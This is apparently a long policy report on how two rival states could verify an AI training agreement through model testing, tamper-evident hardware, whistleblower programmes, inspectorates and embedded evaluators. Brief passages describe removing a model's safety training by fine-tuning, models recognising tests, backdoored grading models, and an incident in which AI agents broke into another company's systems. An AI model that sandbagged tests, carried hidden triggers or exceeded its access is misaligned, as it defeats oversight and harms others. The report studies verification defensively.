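Finally, A might deploy something other than the model it tested. B can keep a hash of the tested weights and later check a random sample of A's customer requests to see whether those weights produced the answers. But changing even one weight changes the hash, and developers update their models often. A would probably object to the delay if it had to repeat every test after each small correction. But if small updates were exempt from testing, A could use one to undo the model's safety training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards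 from GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A FLOP threshold would not catch such a small change, so the agreement would need a rule that covers updates to tested models.

The same weights can also do more in use than they did in the test, for example if A connects the model to the Internet, laboratory equipment or other models. Harack and colleagues say their scheme can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the Internet, because the model could send and receive data through them. B could give the model imitation tools inside the neutral data centre, but a poor imitation might help the model recognise the test.

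### Checking tests that the other side may not read

A has reason to worry that B's secret questions might be designed to extract military or commercial secrets, or rigged so that any model from A would fail. B has reason to worry that A's hidden code might recognise the test and switch to a weaker model. Harack and colleagues' general approach is to let both states inspect the equipment and the code that runs on it, and to keep secret only what must be, such as the questions.

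Even an honest-looking comparison can reveal too much. Harack and colleagues discuss a check in which A supplies a secret description of its electricity grid, B supplies a secret estimate of it, and a computer compares the two to look for undeclared data centres. If B chose its estimates carefully, the differences might reveal where A's largest users of power are. A might also learn how much B's spies already knew. The two states would therefore have to examine each question a program allows, and also what a series of those questions could reveal.

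A could ask B to commit to its questions before the neutral data centre receives the model, so that B couldn't replace them with harder ones after seeing an early result. To check whether the test was rigged, A could have it run on several public models. A model that both states consider harmless should pass, and one that both consider dangerous should fail. B could still include a few questions that only A's model would get wrong, but it would need to know a lot about that model to write them.

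To look for spying, A could inspect a random sample of B's questions. Suppose B commits to 1,000 questions and A then chooses 100 to read, which B can't use again. If 50 of the 1,000 were attempts to learn about A's military, A would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If there were only one, the chance would be 10 per cent. But a single spying question can reveal no more than one bit, and even less if B receives only the total score. B would therefore need many spying questions to learn much, and A would probably catch it if it used that many.

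A could check the remaining 900 without reading them. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state could run its own tests on the other's hidden material inside the secure system. A might use a program that looks for questions about anything other than biology. Harack and colleagues also call for open research on "meta-evaluations", which would show that a private test does what its owner claims and has no other purpose. They don't expect such checks ever to be perfect.

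A's program could itself be a disguised attempt to copy B's questions, so B would want to check it too. The two states can end this cycle of checks only with a program short enough for both to read in full. That may be impossible if B uses an AI model to mark the answers. B might have trained the model to respond to a hidden signal, and nobody yet knows how to rule that out by examining its weights. A would then have to rely on the output limit to keep the damage small.

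If software can't settle a dispute, the states could let a few people look at the secret material. Harack and colleagues imagine assessors who work inside the neutral data centre, see only what A agrees to show them, and send out one bit for each judgement, perhaps with a flag visible from outside. People can notice things that a narrow test would miss, especially in short documents, but they could hardly read a training set of several petabytes.

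Human assessors also can't erase what they have seen, so they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable except perhaps as a last resort to save an important agreement. As a milder commercial precedent, Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive material such as source code in tightly controlled rooms.

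## Making the equipment trustworthy to both sides

Both states must be able to trust a meter on A's power supply, a tap on A's cables and the computers in the neutral data centre. B must know that a device's readings are genuine, and A must know that the device sends out the agreed readings and nothing else. If B supplies the device, A will suspect that it contains a hidden transmitter, and if A supplies it, B will suspect that it reports whatever A wants.

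In nuclear arms control, authentication is how the inspecting side satisfies itself that equipment is genuine and measures correctly, and certification is how the host satisfies itself that the equipment is safe and won't reveal secrets. The two can conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the device before use. Once the host has had a meter alone in a laboratory, the inspectors can't be sure that the host returned it unchanged. If they take it away to check it again, the host has to recertify it.

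### What the nuclear inspectors tried

Radiation from a warhead can confirm what it is, but a detailed measurement may also reveal how it works. Inspectors therefore use an information barrier, a set of hardware and procedures that stands between the detector and the person reading the result. The detector measures a sealed container, a processor compares the measurement with agreed criteria, and the inspectors see only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

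A device that has measured a real weapon may still hold secrets in its memory, so the host will not let it leave. The inspectors then can't take apart the device they used. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take home and examine.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began a multi-year project to develop an information barrier, which NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research foundation, described as robust, simple and relatively inexpensive. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not lawfully teach it how to make them. They therefore tested the design on cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, so that both teams could discuss every technical detail freely, according to a UK government account.

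Norway and Britain also rehearsed an inspection, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state called Torland and Britain playing Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. According to a UK government presentation, the equipment included a mock weapon containing a cobalt source, transport containers and the information barrier. A dry run in November 2008 left "significant work" to do, but the exercise began the next month. In 2009 Luvania's inspectors monitored the dismantling of the mock weapon, and in 2010 the two countries swapped roles.

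The exercises showed that two governments could design such equipment together and practise using it, but not that the barrier would protect the secrets of a real warhead, because none was used. Participants in an EastWest Institute discussion of the project concluded that authenticating the warheads themselves remained a significant challenge. Even a perfect barrier is little use if the host puts a fake weapon in the container. Similarly, a perfect meter would be little use to B if it were on the wrong cable. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a later working paper, reports that work on information barriers was continuing eight years after it began.

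### Why nobody can fully check a finished AI chip

A and B could try to avoid separate devices by relying on the security features of the AI chips, but B would then have to know that those chips contained no hidden circuits. A leading chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. In principle, an examiner could photograph each layer with a scanning microscope, then strip it off to reach the next. But there is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no hidden circuits in the destroyed chip wouldn't guarantee that the others have none.

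B could instead watch the chips being made, but the leading manufacturers keep their designs and methods secret, and their home governments regard those secrets as a matter of economic and even military security. A saboteur would also have many opportunities to introduce flaws that no software update can repair. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* lists malicious circuits in a design bought from another company, tiny changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and a different piece of silicon substituted in the finished package.

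Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available defences in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* and found that none was sufficient alone. They recommend combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips that would do the most damage if corrupted, and using neutral third parties to examine what manufacturers will not show each other.

### Simpler devices, designed and made together

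A power meter's processor doesn't need to perform as well as an AI chip, so A and B could build it on an older production line, where the features are large enough for examiners to image simple chips reliably. Experts from both states could agree on the design, watch production and compare finished samples with the drawings. Harack and colleagues think this cooperation is more realistic for older production lines than for the most advanced ones.

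The approach suits slow, narrow tasks best. A tap on the fastest connections between AI chips has to keep up with their traffic, and an older processor may be too slow. Harack and colleagues expect AI chips and the networks that connect them to lose the most performance, because they have gained the most from recent advances. Scher and Thiergart note that there is little precedent for a fast processor that rival states both trust.

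Both states would also have to read the device's code and confirm that the device runs it. Publishing the design would let outsiders look for mistakes that both governments had missed, and Harack and colleagues suggest paying bounties to anyone who finds a serious flaw. Paying only the first person to report each flaw would give researchers a reason to report quickly. An intelligence service might still keep a flaw secret, since deceiving the other side could be worth far more than the bounty.

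Even if the published design is good, the factory may not have followed it. One way to check is to compare a scan of the chip with its design files, but Baker and colleagues list automating that comparison as an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, simpler circuits have the further advantage that people can check more of the comparison by hand.

### How many devices to take apart

Because a full inspection destroys the device, A and B can inspect only a sample. Suppose they make 1,000 devices, of which somebody has secretly altered 10, and take 100 apart at random. The chance that all 10 altered devices escape is

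(900 ÷ 1,000) × (899 ÷ 999) × … × (891 ÷ 991) ≈ 0.35

so the chance of finding at least one is about 65 per cent. The sample has to grow quickly as alterations become rarer.

| Altered devices in 1,000 | Chance of finding one by opening 100 | Devices to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 2 | 19% | 777 |
| 1 | 10% | 950 |

These figures assume that the examiners recognise every alteration they see. If they recognise only half, the 65 per cent falls to about 40 per cent. The states must also choose the sample after production, using a random number that neither controls. Otherwise, a saboteur could keep the altered devices out of the sample.

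Whether the sample is big enough depends on how much computing the altered devices are meant to hide. Suppose each device monitors 40 of A's 40,000 H100s. To hide a forbidden run on 16,000 chips, A would need to alter 400 devices, and B would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them by opening six. The smaller breach, which takes 4,000 chips, would require 100 altered devices, and B would have to open fewer than 30 for the same chance. Ten altered devices would be harder to find, but they would hide only 400 chips, which would need nearly 20 years to perform 10^26 FLOP.

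A is in a much worse position. B may need to alter only one device to copy A's model and send it out, and A would have to destroy 950 of the 1,000 devices to be reasonably sure of finding it. Harack and colleagues accept that sampling can't protect against an attack that needs only one modified piece of hardware. B has the same difficulty if all the traffic from a data centre passes through one device.

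A therefore needs a way to watch what a device sends, whatever is inside it. The optical splitter in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* provides one, but A still has to make sure B's processor has no hidden radio.

Large-scale teardown has little precedent in AI. Ansari considers ordinary site inspections possible now, but cites an auditing framework whose highest assurance level includes destructive hardware tests. The framework's developers consider that level not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

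### Seals, enclosures and cameras

An inspection is no use to B if A can replace the device afterwards. Engineers try to make equipment tamper-resistant, so that interference is slow and expensive, or tamper-evident, so that interference is hard to conceal. Harack and colleagues regard both as very difficult to achieve against a state with time and money.

The simplest seal may be a patch of glue full of glitter. The particles settle in a random pattern, which inspectors photograph. To hide a break in the seal, A would have to reproduce the position of every visible particle. But the seal shows only that somebody opened the box, and B may not discover this until its next visit.

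*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a quicker response. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that checks and signs information about the chip's work. If sensors detected an attempt to open the enclosure, the second processor would erase its secret signing key so that A could not use it to sign false reports. It could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

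Protection of this kind matters because physical access can defeat security features that work well against remote attacks. In 2025 researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted sensitive data from servers that used Intel's and AMD's confidential computing features. Their attack needed a hardware module costing less than €50 and limited access to the motherboard. A would have much greater access to servers in its own building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against physical attacks by states as an open challenge.

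Enclosures would also have to allow for legitimate repairs. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 run, A's 40,000 chips would have about 19 unexpected interruptions a day. Not all of them would require opening an enclosure, but B could not send an inspector for each one that did. A might replace the whole sealed unit in front of a camera and keep the broken one for B to examine later. If the enclosures destroyed chips automatically, even a low rate of false alarms could be expensive.

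Cameras, microphones, infrared detectors and vibration sensors could watch the hall between visits. Harack and colleagues think the parties can choose sensors that detect tampering but can't pick up what the chips are computing, so A could allow many of them at little risk. Inspectors would check all the equipment when it was installed, then return after repairs, at random times, or when B suspected something specific.

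Some of the building work can follow existing specifications. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which aims to protect valuable models from theft, relies on American government specifications for shielded racks, radio-proof rooms and entrances that admit one person at a time. Shielding would also help B, because a hidden radio could send out data that bypasses a tap. B would have to test the shielding for itself, since A might leave a gap on purpose.

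### Existing data centres or new chips

A and B can add devices to the data centres they already have, or wait for AI chips with better verification features.

| | Adding devices | Waiting for new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Several months for the simplest, according to Harack and colleagues; one to three years for a secure processor and enclosure, according to Scher and Thiergart | Several years before the new chips make up much of the total |
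| Cost | Devices, installation, and spares to take apart | Design and production, then replacement of old chips |
| Who must cooperate | Both governments and the data-centre operators | Also chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and their manufacturers |
| Main weakness | Data may bypass the device | Nobody can fully inspect the chip |

The UK's Council for Science and Technology, in *CST Advice on a Sovereign AI Chip Design Industry*, estimates that a leading chip costs $50–100 million to design and about $100 million to manufacture. If A and B wanted to avoid relying on existing manufacturers, they might also have to pay for a new factory, which costs about $20 billion.

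Adding devices is the better way to start, but "several months" is probably optimistic for anything more than a simple meter. Baker and colleagues point out that the strongest network taps would require new hardware next to the AI chips, which removes much of the advantage of keeping the existing chips. Engineers began work on the verification equipment for the 1987 missile treaty years before the two governments signed it. If A and B wait for a crisis before starting, they may not have that much time.

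### What anyone has built

As of mid-2026, a few groups had hardware running or under construction. Amodo, a British engineering firm, reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that uses network taps and repeated computation to check a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is operating racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its results more useful than a company's own demonstration. These descriptions come from the developers themselves and include no results.

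Other projects were at an earlier stage. TamperSec is developing sealed enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment notice for the company, jonathan h claims that they prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but gives no test results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab* expected to release its first design profile in late 2026 and to support working demonstrations later. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invited engineers to build a full prototype of a system that locates chips by timing their replies.

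Little money has gone into any of this. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical research into verifying international AI agreements. He counts about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects. Milton is asking the British government to fund such work, so he has an interest in presenting the field as small and neglected. But even twice his estimate would be less than the cost of designing one leading chip.

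## Evidence from people

Most of this equipment is still years away, but B could start collecting evidence from people much sooner. A can't carry out a large training run without engineers, managers, builders and suppliers, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues base three of their six verification layers on this. A whistleblower programme encourages insiders to report violations, and in interviews they may reveal one by accident. National intelligence agencies look for evidence without A's help, by recruiting sources, intercepting messages or breaking into computers.

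Each layer could in principle contribute to all four findings.

| Finding | Who might know of a breach | A whistleblower could report | An interview might reveal | Intelligence might find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: declared work is as described | Engineers on the job | That "inference" was really training | Engineers who describe the same job differently | Messages about the real job |
| 1B: declared work meets the rules | Testers, senior managers | That A deployed a model before testing it | A tester who can't say when the tests took place | An order to skip the tests |
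| 2A: no undeclared work on declared chips | Staff who run the cluster | A job missing from the records | An account of a busy week that doesn't fit the records | A copy of the real job schedule |
| 2B: no large hidden clusters | Builders, guards, suppliers, accountants | The address | A supplier who can't explain a large order | Payments for chips or specialist staff |

Intelligence agencies already operate, and the other two layers need no new technology. But *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that whistleblower programmes in other fields have sometimes started slowly, perhaps because few people had heard of them. Potential informants also have to trust a new office before they will risk their careers by contacting it.

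Researchers disagree about how much these methods would achieve. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective any of the three layers would be. Whether whistleblowing works depends on how many accomplices A needs and how loyal they are, and whether interviews work depends on how well those accomplices can lie. A can also hinder foreign spies by using a small team that it vets and watches closely.

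### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose n people know about A's forbidden run, and each has an independent chance q of reporting it. As with random samples of job records, B's chance of getting at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If q is 1 per cent, B has an 87 per cent chance with 200 insiders but only an 18 per cent chance with 20. B would need 161 insiders to reach the proposed goal of 80 per cent.

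The 1 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has good data to replace it. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers, all of whom made reports that had some effect, so the sample can't show how many people knew of similar wrongdoing and said nothing.

The formula also assumes that A's insiders are like any other employees and decide independently. A can undermine both assumptions. Suppose one employee in ten has a 10 per cent chance of reporting and the rest would never report, so the average is still 1 per cent. If A chose 200 people at random, about 20 would be potential whistleblowers, and B would have an 88 per cent chance of receiving a report. If A's loyalty checks removed all but two of those 20, B's chance would fall to 19 per cent.

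Fear can silence everyone at once. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that A frightens its staff so badly that nobody reports, and that otherwise each of the 200 has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. Each person's average chance of reporting is still 1 per cent, but B has only a 49 per cent chance of receiving a report. Even if thousands of people knew, that chance could not rise above 50 per cent.

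A could also divide the work so that only 20 of the 200 understood its purpose, which would reduce B's chance to 18 per cent. Beri and Baker found that at least 90 per cent of their whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Someone who has seen only a small part of the work may not realise there is anything to report.

Reports may also come too late. At least two thirds of the whistleblowers first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but A's run could be over in 180 days. B would have more time if the report came from someone who had helped build the data centre.

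### How many people does a hidden run need?

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers describing three prominent models. The last column of the table shows the result if automation let a tenth as many people do the same work and each still had a 1 per cent chance of reporting.

| Model | Named contributors | Chance of a report | Chance with a tenth as many people |
|---|---|---|---|
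| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 287 | 94% | 25% |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 529 | 99.5% | 41% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 1,254 | Over 99.9% | 72% |

These counts are rough at best. They probably leave out many builders, maintenance workers and suppliers who might notice a secret data centre. But a state copying a known method might need far fewer researchers than a company preparing a product for the public. OpenAI listed only 85 core contributors to GPT-4, and that number would give B a 57 per cent chance.

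According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, AI systems may do much or even all of the research by the time an agreement takes effect. That would help A, because copies of an AI system are easier to hide than a team of scientists. A and B might agree more easily to close monitoring of AI systems than of human researchers, since it raises fewer legal and moral objections. But B could monitor only the systems it knew about.

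A would still need some people to order the run and keep thousands of chips working. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A could remove that training, but whoever removed it would become another possible whistleblower.

A would also have to involve more people to defeat B's technical checks. One hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that many people in a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several layers of approval. Another estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in hardware security, including graduate students. B might be able to identify most of the leading specialists in A and give each a chance to report.

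### One insider who told the truth and one who lied

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows both the value of insiders and how long a state can keep them quiet. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning these weapons, but it secretly expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He revealed that the programme was far larger than Western governments had recognised. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, confirmed much of Pasechnik's account after moving to the United States in 1992.

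The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Even if only 10,000 of them understood its purpose, a 1 per cent chance that each would make a useful report implies about 100 reports. Yet more than 15 years passed before a senior insider gave the West a detailed account, so the average chance must have been far below 1 per cent. A might be able to keep a 180-day run secret much more easily.

The case of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer, shows the opposite danger. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Germans passed his claims to the United States, where officials knew him as Curveball. Satellite images showed a wall where he said trucks had driven through a building, but American analysts set the discrepancy aside. The CIA didn't question him directly until after the invasion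 of Iraq.

In February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used al-Janabi's account in his case against Iraq at the UN Security Council. After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories, and in 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had made them up. He said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

Asylum can help an honest insider escape, but it also gives people a reason to invent stories. B should therefore question the source directly and look for evidence from other sources. Even an accurate tip is most useful as a guide to where to look next. For example, if an engineer says that A has a hidden cluster in a certain factory, B can check whether the factory's power use and deliveries fit the claim.

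### A programme that A might try to suppress

A might sign an agreement that protects whistleblowers and then prevent them from reporting. Secure Internet tools are little help to an employee if A has compromised their computer or can see their screen on camera. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring A to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby office that B controls. Every visit would last equally long, so A couldn't identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed.

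A might leave out people who knew about the forbidden run or send impostors in their place. B could check the people A sends against published research and social media, and ask them questions that someone in the job should be able to answer. An impostor might also decide to report the deception. But some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, so B would have to choose whom to see.

The visits could also reduce the problem of divided work. A would load the relevant part of its declaration onto a computer in the office, and the employee would read it while representatives of both states watched without seeing the screen. B could check a hash to confirm that it matched the declaration A had made elsewhere. An engineer who had never heard of a secret run might still notice that the declaration described her March training job as inference.

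People who report take serious risks. In Beri and Baker's sample, 57 to 67 per cent suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. Half made their first report inside their own organisation, which in a secret state project could mean telling the people who had ordered the violation. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would provide confidential channels, let people report anonymously, and cancel contract terms that forbade protected reports. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests extending asylum to a whistleblower's family, since A could otherwise punish relatives left behind.

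B could offer money as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, although at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers they studied seemed to have moral motives and only 27 per cent seemed to have financial ones. Rewards were rarely available in those cases, so the low figure doesn't mean that money has little effect. But if A broke an agreement with B, B might not collect a fine from which to pay a reward. It would then have to use its own money, and A might see that as bribing A's citizens to spy.

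A will accept such visits only if its employees can't use them to give away other secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that both states agree in advance on what employees may report and what B may ask. A could then ask its employees how B behaved. Harack and colleagues describe a stricter version in which each visitor gives a single yes-or-no answer, and both states see only the combined results.

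One-bit answers protect A's secrets, but they make false reports harder to handle. Suppose 500 employees visit the office, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting a violation, by mistake or out of spite. B would have a 39 per cent chance of receiving at least one false report. If B initially thought there was a 5 per cent chance that A was cheating, and 200 of the visitors would know if it were, at least one "yes" would raise B's estimate only to about 11 per cent. B would also not know where to look. The programme therefore needs a second stage in which a whistleblower can give a place, a date or a job number. Baker and colleagues would pay rewards only when independent evidence confirms the allegation.

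### Lie detectors and secret sources

Interviews would be much more useful if B could tell when someone was lying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes funding research into lie detection, on the grounds that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. American intelligence agencies already use polygraphs to screen their staff, although scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for this.

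In 2003 the US National Research Council used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including ten spies, to illustrate the problem. A polygraph test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If B treated every failed test as evidence of a violation, it would mostly accuse honest scientists.

A reliable lie detector might be worse than an unreliable one. A government could use it to question dissidents or journalists' sources, and A could use it to remove potential whistleblowers before starting a forbidden run. B could easily lose more from the loss of whistleblowers than it gains from better interviews. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because of the potential for abuse.

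The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. But B may not be able to use what its spies find publicly, because if it published a copy of A's secret job schedule, A might work out who had supplied it. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma. B could still use the information privately to decide which declared chips or suspicious buildings to check.

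### Why people are not enough

Harack and colleagues argue that a state with a lot at stake could defeat almost any whistleblower programme. It could keep the forbidden work away from everyone who visits B's office, choose loyal staff and privately threaten their families. B can't verify that no such threats were made. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that whistleblowing can help with relatively open work, such as academic research in open societies, but not with armies or secret government projects.

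Closer surveillance of A's scientists would not solve this problem, because B could monitor every scientist A had named and still not learn about the ones A had left out. The surveillance records would also reveal a great deal about the scientists' private lives and be valuable to any spy who stole them. Harack and colleagues think it would be far easier to account for all of A's advanced chips than for everyone who might know a secret, so they base their main proposals on hardware.

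Baker and colleagues give people a larger role because they don't expect A to avoid every kind of check at once. A small, loyal team is less likely to talk, but it may struggle to build a data centre, hide its power use and falsify the records of thousands of chips. If A recruits more people to do all that, B has a better chance that one of them will report it.

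## Choosing who verifies and reaching a finding

B may have power readings, repeated calculations, test scores and a tip from one of A's engineers, and some of this evidence may conflict. A and B therefore have to agree in advance who will judge the evidence and what happens between the first odd reading and a formal accusation. If they wait until something looks wrong, each will argue for whichever procedure suits its own case.

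### Who could do the checking

A and B could inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and checked what left its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Each government received its results first hand. But mutual inspection lasts only as long as both sides take part. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

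An international inspectorate depends less on any one relationship. The IAEA fills this role for nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) fills it for chemical weapons. In around 2021, the IAEA reported a safeguards staff of about 870, including a core group of 275 inspectors, for more than 1,300 sites. Permanent inspection of data centres would need more people per site. Staffing one post day and night takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, so keeping two inspectors on duty at each of 40 data centres would require at least 336 people.

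Expertise may be harder to find than staff. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that an inspector needs abilities close to the developer's to judge what an AI model can do, whereas a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them.

A third possibility is to certify whole countries. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would check whether each state's laws and regulators met agreed standards. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from states that failed. This indirect structure, similar to the international checks on civil aviation, suits a large group of countries with few big training runs. It would help B much less against A's government, because an audit can establish that A has a competent regulator but not that the regulator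 tells B the truth. The proposal also excludes military AI.

Finally, outside evaluators could work inside AI companies, where they can see things that a test of a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The problem arose long before there was a finished model to test.

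| | The other state | International inspectorate | Certifier of countries | Evaluators inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sites listed in the treaty | Declared sites, and others under agreed rules | The regulator's laws, staff and records | Whatever the company grants |
| Staff | Officials and intelligence analysts | Inspectors from many countries | Small teams of auditors | Small teams of AI specialists |
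| Secrecy | A rival sees the evidence itself | Inspectors may report to their own governments | Reveals least | The company can redact reports |
| Funding | Each state pays for its own inspectors | Contributions from members | Contributions or fees | Donations, or the company |
| Who can block it | The inspected state | The inspected state, or a vote of members | The inspected state | The company or its government |
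| Best suited to | Two rivals with a few large sites | Many states with similar duties | Many states with small AI industries | Judging models and safety practices |

For A and B, mutual inspection is probably the best starting point, because neither would have to persuade a board of other governments before acting. They could add neutral technical staff to help settle disputes. If other countries joined later, a broader body could represent the whole world while keeping permanent seats or extra votes for the leading AI nations, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests. Those privileges might persuade A and B to stay, but other members would have to accept inspections by a body they didn't control.

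### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines 24 of the agency's tools individually instead of debating whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She looks for a counterpart to each tool in model development and in compute, then considers how complex each counterpart would be, whether governments would have to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. She discusses three in detail.

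| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High | Nobody's permission is necessary |
| Voluntary reports beyond a state's legal duties | Companies publish compute totals, incidents and test results | Medium | Some already publish similar reports, but all can stop |
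| Itemised list of nuclear material at each site | Confidential list of chips, servers, memory, network and cooling equipment | Low | No central body can demand it |

The database would take little staff time to run. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers and social media posts, updates twice a day, and uses AI to rank items by relevance. Each analyst then spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the items for the countries they follow.

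Krawec's ratings measure how easy a tool is to introduce, not how well it detects cheating. B would rank the three tools almost in reverse, because a government with a hidden cluster will not publish a paper about it, and a company with something to conceal will leave it out of a voluntary report. The hardware list is the one B needs for findings 2A and 2B. It rates low mainly because no authority exists to require it, but an agreement between A and B would create one.

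In Krawec's account, the nuclear system works because analysts compare what the state declares, what inspectors measure, and what everybody else knows. The same comparison is easy to apply to AI agreements. B could compare A's list of chips with the meter readings from the same building and with public records of A's purchases of cooling equipment.

Two nuclear inspection powers would also help B look for hidden halls in or near A's data centres. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, describes how inspectors compare a facility's declared design with the actual building, and how "complementary access" lets them visit additional places.

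Tools that measure nuclear material do not carry over to AI. Inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth and find particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, but a training run leaves no comparable trace once its files are deleted. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of these physical measurements, so an "IAEA for AI" might copy the institution without the evidence that made it credible. This objection is strong for a rule about dangerous capabilities but weaker for a limit on training, since inspectors can at least count chips and measure the power they use.

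### Evaluators inside American companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Later that month, leading AI companies signed the voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. They pledged to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) puts it. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

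Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. In October it gave six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR is allowed to criticise in public. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

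In a separate project, METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was able to state its main conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

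METR could still disagree with the company in public, which is good evidence of independence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. However, a foreign government reading the two reports would have to take much of the reasoning on trust. Anthropic also lists compute and training information among the things it can't share publicly, and B would need these facts to check a limit on training.

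OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to undermine their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR and Goodfire will study models in training and the systems that monitor them.

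Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

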